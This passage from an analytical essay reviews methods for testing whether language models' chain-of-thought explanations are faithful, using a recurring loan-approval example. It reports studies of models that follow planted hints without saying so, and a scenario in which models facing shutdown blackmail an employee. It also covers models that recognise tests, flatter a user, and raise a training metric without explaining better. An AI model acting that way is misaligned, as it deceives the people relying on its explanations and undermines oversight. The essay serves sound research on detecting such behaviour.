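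This is weak evidence, because more attempts can only raise the chance of at least one mention. If a model mentions the hint 13% of the time, independently on each attempt, the chance that it does so at least once in 16 attempts is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%. Zaman and Srivastava reply that the curve stayed nearly flat for two other kinds of hint, which they think random mentions wouldn't explain. But the curve would also be flat if the models almost never mentioned those hints. A rejected applicant also gets only one explanation, which could omit a factor that the model would mention at least once in 16 attempts.

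Their other argument is stronger. They took reasoning that the model had written under a hint without mentioning it, and attached it to the question with no hint. The natural indirect effect measures how much this raises the probability of the hinted answer:

NIE = average of p(hinted answer | question, reasoning written under the hint) − p(hinted answer | question, original reasoning)

If the probability rises from 0.10 to 0.40, the effect is 0.30. When the hint was the expert's opinion, the effect was reliably above zero for every small model and task. The reasoning therefore carried part of the hint's influence on the answer.

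Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, examined where in the reasoning a hint takes effect. They took 40 chains of thought that had followed a hint without mentioning it, cut each one off after every sentence in turn, and had the model finish it 100 times from each cut without the hint. The share of completions that gave the hinted answer usually rose gradually as more of the reasoning was kept, with no single sentence responsible. With the hint, the model also wrote "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, 30% less often. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning" and regard it as genuine but biased.

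Suppose a note from the branch manager leads the loan model to focus on an applicant's low income, and the model then rejects her for it. The explanation "low income" describes a real step in the decision, but she would have got the loan without the note. Zaman and Srivastava are right that leaving out the note doesn't make the explanation false. Still, someone checking for improper influence needs to know about the note, which is why Barez and colleagues want further verification before anyone relies on a chain of thought. The hint test measures whether a model discloses a known influence, which is useful to know but narrower than faithfulness.

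### Editing the chain of thought

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested whether a model's reasoning affects its answer at all. They gave a large model eight sets of multiple-choice questions and edited its chains of thought. In one test, they cut the reasoning short and asked for an answer immediately. In another, a second model put a mistake into one sentence, and the original model continued from there. They also reworded the opening sentences of the reasoning.

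In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two figures to get 7.2%. The researchers then changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning. The model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67% instead of 7.2%, so the reasoning clearly influenced its answer.

The results varied widely between tasks. Lanham and colleagues edited the reasoning at different points and scored each task by roughly the average share of answers that changed. For algebra problems, the score was 0.44 when they cut the reasoning short and 0.52 when they added a mistake. For easy science questions, the scores were 0.02 and 0.07.

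The question stays the same in these tests, so nobody has to write a matched application. But the edited reasoning is also an input, and the model has to continue text that it would not have written. Suppose a researcher changes "$28,000" to "$82,000" in the loan model's reasoning. The application still gives the lower figure, so the model may correct the error and reject the applicant as before. The test would count the unchanged decision as a sign that the model ignores its reasoning, even though the model had to use that reasoning to find the error.

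To attribute a changed answer to a mistake, the researcher needs two chains of thought that differ only in that mistake. Lanham and colleagues judged that at least 80% of the mistakes they inserted were plausible, so up to 20% may not have been. Their test of reworded reasoning could have provided a paraphrase baseline, but they reported its effect on accuracy, which hardly changed. As with reworded questions, accuracy can stay steady even when many individual answers change.

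Cutting the reasoning short doesn't show why an answer stays the same. The model may have settled on it before it began to reason, or the first few sentences may have been enough. Lanham and colleagues also point out that reasoning written after the conclusion is settled can still be faithful. They had no independent way to find out how the model reached its answers.

### Faithfulness as disguised accuracy

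To compare models of different sizes, Lanham and colleagues used a quicker measure, the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer with and without a chain of thought. They treated a high share as a sign of unfaithfulness. By this measure, larger models were mostly less faithful than a medium-sized one.

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the comparison on three other families of models. Some weak models chose the same letter whatever the options were, so their answers matched for a reason unrelated to faithfulness. To correct for this, Bentham and colleagues divided each model's score by how often it chose the same letter when the options were shuffled. Accuracy explained 2.5% of the variation in the scores before the correction and 74% after it, with more accurate models looking less faithful.

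Simple arithmetic explains some of this. A model that is right 95% of the time both with and without reasoning must give the same answer on at least 90% of questions. It will score as unfaithful even if its reasoning describes exactly how it reached each answer. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) tries to separate this effect from actual unfaithfulness. It still uses Lanham and colleagues' tests, but repeats the analysis with a control for the model's confidence in its answer and again with correct answers only.

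### Matching one step at a time

Ye, Wong and colleagues (*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, 2026) tried to make the edited reasoning less strange. They changed one step at a time, for example turning "15 × 2 = 30" into "15 × 2 = 32". They kept an edit only if it changed the length by at most two tokens and didn't make the text much less probable under the model. These conditions are the ones for a matched pair, applied to a reasoning step instead of a loan application.

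They then deleted everything after the altered step and measured the model's margin, which is how far the score of the right answer exceeds that of the best wrong one. If the margin falls from 4 to 1, that is a drop of 75%. On school mathematics, the average drop was about 96% for a DeepSeek model, 97% for a Llama model and 61% for Gemma 2 9B. On logic puzzles, the margin fell by 84% for the DeepSeek model and 21% for the Llama model, but grew by 52% for Gemma. Gemma got 99% of these puzzles right, and Ye and colleagues conclude that its reasoning was a rationalisation that interfered with an answer it already had.

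The deletion makes these numbers hard to interpret. The original reasoning ran to the end, where a mathematics solution normally states the result, while the altered version stopped at the mistake. Much of the 96% could come from the missing steps. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that a small drop may only mean the earlier steps were sufficient. They also didn't filter their control paraphrases the way they filtered the mistakes, so the two kinds of edit may differ in length and fluency. A better comparison would stop both versions at the same step, one with the mistake and one with a matched paraphrase.

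### Letting the model write the edit

Macar and colleagues replace hand edits with resampling. They return to a chosen point in the chain of thought, have the model continue many times, and keep the continuations in which the next sentence expresses the idea they want to test. This way, the model continues from a sentence it could plausibly have written there.

One study compared inserted sentences with resampled ones in a fictional scenario where a model learns that a company is about to shut it down and can blackmail an employee to prevent this. Handwritten sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern had little effect on how often the models chose blackmail. Sentences copied from other models, or from the same model in another context, had no more effect. Resampled sentences had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail altogether. The models showed no visible reaction to 24.5%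 of the handwritten sentences, compared with 11.4% of the resampled ones. When a hand edit has little effect, the reason may therefore be only that the sentence didn't fit the surrounding reasoning.

Resampling also helps when the model restates a deleted idea. If a researcher deletes a sentence about low income, the loan model may make the same point two sentences later, and the deletion will seem to have no effect. Macar and colleagues resample until the idea stays out of the rest of the reasoning. In the blackmail scenario, statements about self-preservation were the easiest to remove, and removing them hardly changed the decision, so self-preservation doesn't seem to have driven the models' decision even though they gave it as a reason.

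The same paper applies resampling to a more ordinary decision, whether to interview a job applicant. Qwen3-8B was given the same résumés under names that suggested different races and genders. Its reasoning almost never mentioned race or gender, but the names affected which points it raised, such as whether the applicant was overqualified. On average, these points statistically accounted for 77.5% of the difference in decisions between Black women and white men. Names also suggest things other than race and gender, so resampling the reasoning doesn't produce pairs of résumés that differ only in those two respects.

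Resampling makes edited reasoning less strange, but someone still has to decide whether two sentences express the same idea. Macar and colleagues use the distance between embeddings for this. In Le and colleagues' study, that distance had almost no relation to how strongly people thought an edit disturbed the reasoning. A continuation that expresses doubt may also differ from the original in other ways that affect the model's decision. Resampling takes a lot of computation, with 100 continuations for each sentence in the blackmail experiments, and it can't test an idea that the model would never express at that point.

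## Which tests do without matched pairs, and what do they assume instead?

Researchers can test an explanation using real loan applications from a bank's files, thousands of which differ from one another in only a few details. Because nobody edited these applications, few contain unlikely combinations such as a part-time cashier earning $80,000. Two real applicants rarely form a matched pair, since people with different incomes usually differ in other ways too. But someone who knows why the model rejected one applicant should still be better at guessing what it will decide about the other.

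Mayne and colleagues base their measure, normalized simulatability gain (NSG), on this idea. A model makes a decision about one record and explains it. A second model, the predictor, then reads a similar record and guesses what the first model will decide. It guesses once knowing only the original decision, and once with the explanation as well. NSG is the improvement in accuracy as a share of the largest improvement possible:

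NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the gain is 9 percentage points out of a possible 30, so NSG is 30%.

The test doesn't need matched pairs because it doesn't identify which difference between the records changed the decision. It compares two guesses about the same pair, so any unwanted difference between the records is present for both.

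Mayne and colleagues took 1,000 pairs of records from each of seven datasets, on subjects such as heart disease, staff turnover and moral dilemmas. The records in a pair differ in at most two features, such as a patient's age and blood pressure. Across 18 models, explanations raised the average accuracy of five predictors by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which gives an NSG of 11% to 37%.

They used real records because they saw three faults in earlier counterfactuals. Most tests change one concept at a time, so they can't show whether an explanation captures how several factors combine. Others use random insertions or loosely controlled rewriting, which produce irrelevant or unrealistic text. Even the more careful method in *Walk the Talk?* produced medically inconsistent patients when they applied it to breast cancer records. Finally, some counterfactuals are so far from the original that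 they test general knowledge. Suppose a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea, and its explanation compares their weights. To predict whether the model would also answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, an observer has to know what weight it would give for a dollar bill.

The first criticism also applies to matched pairs. A matched pair is still better than NSG for finding out whether gender affected a decision, because NSG measures how informative the explanation is as a whole.

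It also works on models that ignore planted hints. In a summary of their research, Mayne and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 had started to reliably ignore such hints, and that Anthropic retired the hint test for Claude Sonnet 4.5. If a model never follows a hint, its explanations have no hint's influence to disclose. This test can still be used because any useful model will change its decision for some pairs of real records.

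### Does a helpful explanation describe the model?

NSG assumes that an explanation helps the predictor only by describing how the model decides. Mayne and colleagues' own results give a reason to doubt this. When they replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer, the GPT-5 models still scored 31.7%, compared with 35.9% with their own explanations. The Gemma 3 models scored 33.2%, compared with 35.0%.

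In all five families, models scored higher with their own explanations, by 1.7 to 4.3 points. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models know things about themselves that outsiders can't learn from their answers. Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage when they trained two small models to predict their own behaviour and each other's. But even if the advantage is real, roughly nine-tenths of the score remains when the explanation comes from another model. NSG can't distinguish between two possible reasons for this. Different models may weigh a patient's age in much the same way, in which case the other model's explanations were accurate too, or a sensible account of the problem may help the predictor whether or not the model reasoned that way.

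Real records can also hide a false explanation. If income and postcode are correlated in the bank's files, a predictor that relies on explanations citing income will often guess the model's decision correctly, even if the model uses postcode. An application with a different income but the same postcode would show that the explanation is false, but the files may contain few such applications.

A good average can hide harmful explanations. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five predictors to guess wrong, which happened in about 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and its explanation was a principle of "not taking active measures". When the genders were swapped, it swerved into the men.

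Some wrong guesses are due to inconsistent decisions, which no explanation could make fully predictable. Mayne and colleagues estimated that this inconsistency limits NSG to at most 78% for Qwen3-32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B. Both models scored about 35%, so inconsistency accounts for only part of the shortfall.

The method suits a narrow range of decisions. The main experiments use tables and allow only two answers. Ordinary text has no fixed features to count, so for a set of social bias questions Mayne and colleagues had a language model write the counterfactuals, which brings back the problems of editing. The result also depends on the predictor and the dataset. Small open models were more likely to change their guess when given a different record, and the average NSG was 6.0% on the moral dilemmas but 42.8% on diabetes records. Mayne and colleagues also found rare signs that models recognised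 the test as a test, which might lead a model to explain itself differently than it would to a customer.

### Why no choice of test inputs is neutral

The large difference between datasets raises the question of which inputs a test should use. Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026), in *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, prove that the choice of inputs can decide the result. They start from the sufficiency test for attributions, which keeps only the words an attribution marks as important. A written explanation doesn't select words, so they consider all other inputs that could have received the same explanation. The explanation is sufficient if the model's outputs for those inputs match its output for the original.

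Their theorem covers an explanation if the model can give different outputs to inputs that share it. Such an explanation can be sufficient under one distribution of inputs (how often each kind of input occurs) and insufficient under another.

Suppose the loan model rejects everyone who earns less than $30,000 and asks to borrow more than $5,000, and its explanation for these rejections is "The applicant earns less than $30,000." One branch of the bank handles only car loans of at least $10,000. The model rejects every applicant there who fits the explanation, so the explanation is sufficient at that branch. At another branch, half of the low earners ask for $500 and the model approves them, so the same explanation is insufficient there.

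If an explanation doesn't determine the output, a researcher can make it look sufficient by testing it only on inputs that get the original output, or insufficient by including inputs that don't. "The applicant earns less than $30,000 and wants more than $5,000" would pass at both branches because it determines the decision for every applicant it describes.

Any set of test inputs therefore favors some kinds of input over others. Deleting words produces broken sentences, for example, and a hospital's records cover only that hospital's patients. For the loan model, the applications the bank receives are a sensible choice, but a score based on them may not hold for another bank.

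Nguyen and colleagues have the model write the alternative inputs itself. The model answers a question and explains its answer, then writes other inputs that fit the explanation and answers those too. The researchers compare the new answers with the original one to test what they call self-consistent sufficiency. They found that explanations were generally insufficient, even though letting the model write its own test should favour it. The scores were only weakly related to a model's size or accuracy. They agreed with the results of tests aimed at particular influences, such as planted hints, where both kinds of test applied.

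Instead of using matched pairs, the method assumes that a model can write a fair range of inputs that fit its own explanation. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) gives some reason to doubt this. Models asked to alter an input so that their own decision would change struggled to do so without altering more than necessary. They did not spontaneously try to predict their own decisions, and telling them to do so did not significantly help. Writing inputs that fit an explanation is a different task, but it could go wrong in a similar way. Given the explanation "The applicant's income is too low", a loan model might write ten near-copies of the original application, or ten applications from people with no income. It would reject them all, and the explanation would look more sufficient than it is for the bank's real customers.

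### Changing one field, or keeping only that field

If the input is a form, a researcher can change one field without rewriting any sentences. In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) had models match each of 100 invented clients with one of 13 financial advisers. Each client had 18 fields, such as age, income and financial goals, and the models named three as the most influential in their choice.

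The researchers scored each field for necessity and sufficiency. To measure necessity, they changed only that field and counted how often the model chose a different adviser in three attempts. To measure sufficiency, they kept that field, replaced the other 17 with "[UNKNOWN]", and counted how often the model made its original choice. In a second task, models rated the risk of prompts that contained three or four risky passages, and the researchers removed or kept one passage at a time.

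They tested eight models, counting different reasoning settings of GPT-5.4 separately. For the advisers, the models' rankings of their three fields correlated with each score at about 0.35 on average. For the risk ratings, the correlations were 0.43 with necessity and 0.58 with sufficiency. In 58% of the adviser cases, at least one field the model hadn't named scored higher than the weakest field it had named, by either measure.

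The 58% figure may exaggerate the problem, because it compares the best of 15 unnamed fields with the worst of three named ones. Suppose all 18 fields were equally important, and changing any of them changed the choice half the time, independently on each attempt. At least one unnamed field would then change the choice on all three attempts about 87% of the time (1 − (7/8)¹⁵), while the weakest named field almost never would. The models ran at temperature zero, so their three attempts probably agreed more often than independent attempts would, but the 58% should still be compared with the rate expected by chance.

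Scoring fields in this way assumes that they can vary independently. Pawar and colleagues changed one field at a time to the most different value available, for example by moving income from the lowest band to the highest. Each edit is exact, but the resulting combination of values may not describe a believable client.

Their results also depended on how much they changed the text. Replacing the top-ranked risky passage with one from a contrasting category changed the rating 71% of the time. Replacing it with another passage from the same category changed the rating 31% of the time, and this figure was about the same for the second- and third-ranked passages. The same-category replacement is a rough paraphrase baseline. Removing the third-ranked passage changed the rating only 22% of the time, so this passage may have had no influence beyond ordinary instability, although the 22% and 31%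 figures may not cover the same models.

### Trying many imperfect edits

CHIVE, the automated system that Karvonen and colleagues used to trace a coding mistake to parameter names, looks for the causes of odd behaviour in thousands of conversations. It collects 30 responses to each prompt, and Claude Opus 4.6 checks them for unexpected behaviour. An agent then makes 5 to 15 edits to the prompt to test possible causes, and a separate model judges how well the results support the agent's explanation. In one case, a model turned a light-hearted comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt contained the words "I'm hooked on being accepted". When "hooked on" was replaced with "love", the story remained a comedy.

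No single edit has to be perfect, because different edits are likely to have different faults. The researchers test other explanations against what happened after each edit, rather than against the agent's own explanation. A predictor reads the original conversation and a claim that a particular edit would change the behaviour. The claim counts as true if the edit changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and false if the change was 15 points or less. A good explanation should help the predictor tell true claims from false ones. Three tools that interpret a model's internal activity didn't help the predictor do better than it did by reading the conversation alone.

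CHIVE doesn't use matched pairs. Instead, it requires large effects and uses a model to judge which edits changed several things at once. Its thresholds suit odd behaviour with a clear cause, but they can miss smaller effects. For example, if swapping an applicant's gender raised the chance of rejection by 12 points, CHIVE would count the claim that gender changed the decision as false.

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run this test could make the edit and see what happens, instead of relying on an explanation. They intend the test as a stand-in for questions that no clean edit can settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected it was being tested. We don't know how well results on questions that an edit can settle carry over to questions that it can't.

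### Changing the model instead of the input

In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) edit the model instead of the input. They argue that deleting a step from a chain of thought doesn't remove the knowledge behind it, so the model may reconstruct the step from its parameters.

One test splits a chain of thought into sentences. For each sentence, it briefly trains a copy of the model to make that sentence less probable, which is called unlearning. The copy then answers the original question without a chain of thought. If the answer changes, the sentence counts as faithful, and the whole chain counts as faithful if any sentence does. A finer score measures how far the probability of the original answer falls.

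Suppose the loan model's reasoning includes the sentence "People who earn under $30,000 rarely repay a loan of this size." If the model unlearns this belief and then approves the applicant, it probably relied on it. The test makes less sense for "The applicant earns $28,000", because the model can still read that in the application.

The researcher now needs two models that differ only in one piece of knowledge, instead of two matched applications. To check whether anything else changed, Tutek and colleagues ask each altered model 20 other questions from the same dataset. For three of the four models they tested, 95% to 98% of those answers stayed the same on average, and scores on a general exam hardly changed.

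That is a close match, but the whole chain counts as faithful if even one answer changes. If unlearning a sentence has a 3% chance of changing an unrelated answer, a chain of six sentences has about a 17% chance of passing by accident (1 − 0.97⁶). The risk may be greater for the question being tested, since the sentence is about the same subject. Unlearning irrelevant sentences to the same degree would provide a baseline.

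Tutek and colleagues see three possible reasons why an answer doesn't change after unlearning: the unlearning missed the reasoning that mattered, the model had another way to reach the same answer, or the explanation was unfaithful. They therefore treat the share of chains that pass as a lower bound on faithfulness, but the bound holds only if few chains pass by accident.

Zaman and Srivastava point out that the test also applies only when the model gives the same answer with and without a chain of thought. This excludes the cases where the reasoning clearly mattered because writing it out changed the answer. A bank that rents its loan model also cannot use this test or other methods that involve retraining.

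### Training models on the test

Tests based on prediction give each explanation a score, which developers can use to train models. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) reward a model when its reasoning helps a second model, the simulator, predict the first model's answer to a related question. In one version, the original question contains a planted hint and the related question doesn't. If the reasoning misleads the simulator, the model rewrites it to say how the hint influenced the answer. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the successful version and less likely to produce the failed one.

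On one task, the simulator detected 87% of hint-driven answers, up from 12%, and wrongly blamed the hint in fewer than 3% of the other cases, so the model hadn't learned to blame every answer on a hint. In one example, a user asked whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last donut and said she thought it wasn't. The trained model first argued that it was wrong, then wrote that it would "adjust my response to align with your perspective".

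Hase and Potts trained the model on six kinds of hint and tested it on six others, where it also improved a great deal. But it learned a narrower skill than reporting whatever influenced it. A combined measure of detections and false alarms rose from 34% to 72% for ordinary hints, but only from 53% to 57% for hints that argued against an answer instead of for one. On more varied questions without hints, training raised the simulator's accuracy by only about 2 points. Hase and Potts found no transfer between training with hints and training without them.

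A score can also rise without the explanations improving. On two of the four datasets without hints, the simulator's accuracy rose because the model's answers became easier to predict, even for a simulator that couldn't see the reasoning. At the extreme, a loan model that rejected every applicant and explained that it rejects every applicant would be perfectly predictable.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should train models for self-consistency, which includes agreement between what models do and how they describe it. Training can change either the description or the behaviour to make the two agree. *Self-CTRL* (2026) uses this agreement as a training objective. For example, a model that says it refuses requests that encourage discrimination is consistent only if it does refuse them. Pres and colleagues acknowledge that a model could satisfy a consistency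 measure in unhelpful ways, such as becoming so cautious that it never contradicts itself. They recommend combining this training with ordinary rewards for being helpful and specific. Those rewards would discourage a loan model from rejecting everyone, but they wouldn't ensure that its explanations for the remaining rejections were faithful.

Once developers train a model on a measure, a high score is weaker evidence of faithfulness, because the model may have learned only to raise the score. Karvonen and colleagues saw an example of this when they trained models on CHIVE's written explanations. The new explanations helped weak simulators predict the models' behaviour, so a developer who checked them only with a weak simulator would have seen an improvement. But they misled strong simulators, because they contained confident, specific predictions that were often wrong.

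Testing on new questions is a partial safeguard. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) trains on 4,520 questions made with CHIVE and keeps 200 for testing, with no prompt in both sets, so a model can't pass by remembering the prompts. But CHIVE produced both sets, so a model could still do well by learning what kinds of edit CHIVE tends to make. The results would be more convincing if a model trained to predict the effects of edits also did better on a test that works differently, such as unlearning.

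## How can a faithfulness test itself be checked?

Suppose the loan model's explanations pass one faithfulness test and fail another. The bank can't check which test is right, because nobody knows the model's real reasons. Researchers have tried to address this problem by building artificial cases in which they know the reasons in advance. Some also doubt that the usual tests measure faithfulness at all.

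### Faithfulness or self-consistency?

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that tests based on inputs and outputs measure only self-consistency, which is agreement among a model's own outputs. Even if an explanation is consistent with a decision, separate processes may have produced them. They compare such a test to a police interrogation, in which a suspect may tell a consistent story for hours and still be lying. Similarly, a model may seem consistent only because nobody has found the input edit that reveals an inconsistency. They would prefer a test closer to a lie detector, which relies on internal signs that are hard to suppress.

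The example of the model that added 36 and 59 strongly supports this argument. The digit-by-digit method it described gives the right total for any two numbers, so as long as the model kept adding correctly, changing the numbers would never contradict its explanation. Lindsey and colleagues had to look inside the model to find the lookup table.

Siegel and colleagues still call these tests faithfulness tests. If a researcher changes an applicant's income and the probability of rejection falls, she has learned that the model's decision for that applicant depends on income. This is a fact about the model's reasoning, whichever internal parts are involved, and she can check whether the explanation reflects it. Siegel and colleagues also doubt that examining a model's internals is always more reliable. In 2022, Burns and colleagues proposed using a model's internal activity to detect answers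 that contradict the model's "knowledge". Later work found that the method often picked up features unrelated to knowledge.

I think each side is right about a different kind of explanation. "The decision depended on her income" is a claim about what the model used, and changing the income can test it. "I divided her income by twelve and compared it with the repayment" is a claim about procedure, and a different procedure could give the same decision for every applicant. Siegel and colleagues' argument also depends on a matched pair of inputs. If the higher income made the application look false, the researcher has learned only that the model responded to something the edit changed.

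Parcalabescu and Frank concede that access to a model's internals wouldn't fully settle whether an explanation is faithful, because it is unclear how similar the processes behind an answer and its explanation have to be. Internal measures also need interpreting. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) uses gradients to compare how much an answer depends on the prompt and on the chain of thought, and treats influence from the prompt that bypasses the chain of thought as unfaithful. But a loan model that rereads the application to check its own reasoning would also show this direct influence.

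### Comparing the answer with the explanation

Parcalabescu and Frank propose a measure called CC-SHAP, which doesn't require anyone to write an edited input. It uses SHAP to estimate how much each token of the input contributed to the answer, then does the same for every token of the explanation and averages the results. To make the two comparable, it converts contributions into shares:

r_j = φ_j / Σ |φ_i|

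Here φ_j is the contribution of token j, and the sum is over all input tokens. The score is the cosine similarity between the shares for the answer and the shares for the explanation. It is 1 when the two sets of shares are in the same proportions, and can fall as low as −1.

Suppose income, length of employment and postcode have shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 in a rejection, and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in its explanation. The score is about 0.98. If postcode instead has a share of 0.8 in the rejection and income has a share of 0.8 in the explanation, with all other shares at 0.1, the score is about 0.26.

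SHAP masks parts of the input to make its estimates, so CC-SHAP still relies on how the model responds to incomplete text. It also measures which words influenced the explanation, which can differ from the reasons stated in the explanation. If the postcode led the model both to reject the applicant and to give low income as the reason, the postcode would dominate both sets of shares, and the misleading explanation would score well. Parcalabescu and Frank present CC-SHAP as a self-consistency measure that gets closer to the model's workings, and don't claim that it measures faithfulness.

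They ran it alongside earlier tests on 11 models and five tasks, using 100 examples per task. When Llama 2 7B had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, 65% of its explanations passed the insertion test and 1% passed a planted-hint test.

The two figures describe different explanations, which makes the gap between them less serious. The insertion test covered explanations written after the answer, while the hint test covered chains of thought. There may also have been little reasoning to explain, because the model was right only 23% of the time without a chain of thought and 32% with one, while guessing would give 33%.

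Tests can give opposite results for the same model because they score an unchanged answer differently. GPT-2's answers hardly ever changed, whichever test the researchers ran. An unchanged answer counts as a pass if they planted a hint or reworded the reasoning, but as a failure if they cut the reasoning short or replaced it with dots. On the same task, GPT-2 therefore scored 100% on the hint and rewording tests and 0% on the other two.

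### Pairs of explanations with a known answer

Comparing tests with one another can't show which of them is right. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) try to find out by editing the information stored in a model. They might edit one copy to represent Rihanna as a researcher and another to represent her as a lawyer. Both copies should answer no when asked whether she is a singer. "Rihanna is a researcher" is then a faithful explanation of the first copy's answer but not of the second's.

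A good metric should give the faithful explanation in each pair a higher score than the unfaithful one. A pair counts as 1 if the metric ranks it correctly, 0.5 if the scores tie and 0 if the order is wrong. The average over all pairs is the metric's diagnosticity, which would be about 0.5 for random scores.

Zaman and Srivastava used four tasks: checking facts, completing analogies, counting objects and answering questions that need several steps. In the main experiments, they made each edit by stating the new fact in the prompt. They also supplied explanations written to fit the edits, because the models' own explanations often did not mention the edits. In the table, the first figure in each cell is for Qwen 2.5 7B and the second is for Gemma 2 9B.

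| Metric | Facts | Analogies | Counting | Several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace reasoning with dots | 0.828 / 0.893 | 0.561 / 0.810 | 0.630 / 0.843 | 0.682 / 0.585 |
| Cut reasoning short | 0.756 / 0.838 | 0.534 / 0.859 | 0.566 / 0.724 | 0.468 / 0.435 |
| Add a mistake | 0.534 / 0.427 | 0.590 / 0.639 | 0.614 / 0.579 | 0.542 / 0.402 |
| Reword reasoning | 0.556 / 0.525 | 0.535 / 0.430 | 0.425 / 0.385 | 0.448 / 0.525 |
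| CC-SHAP, chain of thought | 0.559 / 0.598 | 0.318 / 0.939 | 0.539 / 0.506 | 0.442 / 0.488 |
| CC-SHAP, explanation after answer | 0.554 / 0.540 | 0.345 / 0.898 | 0.551 / 0.466 | 0.438 / 0.658 |
| Simulatability | 0.501 / 0.507 | 0.501 / 0.501 | 0.499 / 0.500 | 0.502 / 0.512 |

Replacing the reasoning with dots did best overall and was the only metric to score reliably above 0.5 on every task with both models. Simulatability stayed close to 0.5 throughout, probably because it can take only a few values for a single example and so produces many ties.

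Zaman and Srivastava measured how far the answer's probability moved, while Lanham and colleagues had recorded only whether the answer changed. The new scoring helped three of the four metrics that alter the reasoning. With the original pass-or-fail scoring, the dots metric scored 0.500 instead of 0.828 on Qwen's fact-checking questions, and none of the four scored above 0.571 on any task. The fourth metric, which rewords the reasoning, scored higher with pass-or-fail scoring on three of Qwen's four tasks.

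Because the edit is in the prompt, the faithful explanation agrees with the prompt and the unfaithful one contradicts it. A metric could therefore score the faithful explanation higher just for this agreement, without detecting how the model reached its answer. Zaman and Srivastava partly address this by repeating three of the tasks with MEMIT, which changes a fact by altering some of the model's parameters. The metrics' scores changed significantly only on the fact-checking task.

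This procedure can't check the insertion test, which requires the model to write a new explanation after each edit. It therefore can't check the tests that depend most directly on matched pairs of inputs.

### Does an edit give the model only one new reason?

The procedure assumes that the edit worked and that the model answered because of it. To check this, Zaman and Srivastava measured which explanation in each pair the edited model predicted better, expecting it to be the faithful one. The better-predicted explanation was almost always the faithful one for facts, but less than half the time for analogies. They suspect that the analogy edits, which changed countries' capitals, conflicted with facts the models had learned too well. We may therefore learn little about CC-SHAP from its wide range of scores on analogies, from 0.318 to 0.939.

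Even a modest number of failed edits would distort the scores. Suppose a metric picks the truly faithful explanation 90% of the time, but failed edits have left the labels reversed for 20% of the pairs. Its diagnosticity would be 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, and even a perfect metric would score only 0.8.

An edit may also change more than the researchers intended. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, measure this by working out what a model would have written if someone had edited it first. A language model gives every possible next token a score, then chooses partly at random. They describe the choice as adding a random number to each score and taking the largest total:

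next token = the w with the largest ℓ(w) + u(w)

Here ℓ(w) is the model's score for token w, and u(w) is a random number drawn from a Gumbel distribution. Choosing the token with the highest total of the two reproduces the model's usual probabilities. Suppose "Paris" has a score of 2.0 and "Rome" 1.0, and their random numbers are 0.3 and 0.9. "Paris" is chosen, with a total of 2.3 against 1.9. If an edit swaps the two scores and the random numbers stay the same, "Rome" is chosen, with 2.9 against 1.3.

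Ravfogel and colleagues take a sentence the original model has written, infer random numbers that could have produced it, and reuse those numbers to generate a second sentence with the edited model. Any difference between the two sentences then comes from the edit rather than from random sampling.

One experiment used MEMIT to edit two copies of GPT-2 XL so that one placed the Louvre in Rome and the other placed koalas in New Zealand. It then generated 500 sentences for each copy from the first five words of random Wikipedia sentences, which were unlikely to be about the Louvre or koalas. The edited versions typically differed from the originals by 10% to 15%, and MEMIT was the most precise of the methods tried.

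The edit also failed to move the Louvre to Rome in 45.4% of the sentences that had originally placed it in Paris, leaving it in Paris instead. It changed other details as well. For example, one original sentence credited Bernard le Gendre with establishing the museum in Paris in 1308, while its counterpart credited Pope Hadrian with establishing it in Rome in 1108.

This may not be a malfunction, because a pope is a sensible founder for a museum in Rome. Raising the cashier's income to $80,000 creates the same difficulty, since one new fact makes others more or less likely. In the Rihanna example, an edit might lower the model's confidence about who she is. The model could then answer that she is not a singer for that reason, in which case "Rihanna is a researcher" would not be a faithful explanation.

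GPT-2 XL is an old model. In a sentence, one different token can change everything after it, so the effect on a yes-or-no answer may be smaller. Ravfogel and colleagues also acknowledge that other ways of describing the random choice would give the same probabilities but different counterfactual sentences.

### Training a model to have known preferences

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained preferences into models by showing them many decisions. They gave 100 characters each a different kind of choice to make, such as Macbeth choosing between condos. Every option had five attributes, such as ceiling height. They gave each attribute a random weight from −100 to 100, and the character always chose the option with the higher weighted total. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices per character, without showing them the weights.

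The researchers then had the models make new choices and used these to estimate the weights the models were using. The estimates had correlations of 0.84 and 0.87 with the intended weights, so the training had mostly worked. In separate conversations, the models reported how heavily they weighed each attribute. The correlation between the reported and estimated weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Without the training, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about condos can't explain the result.

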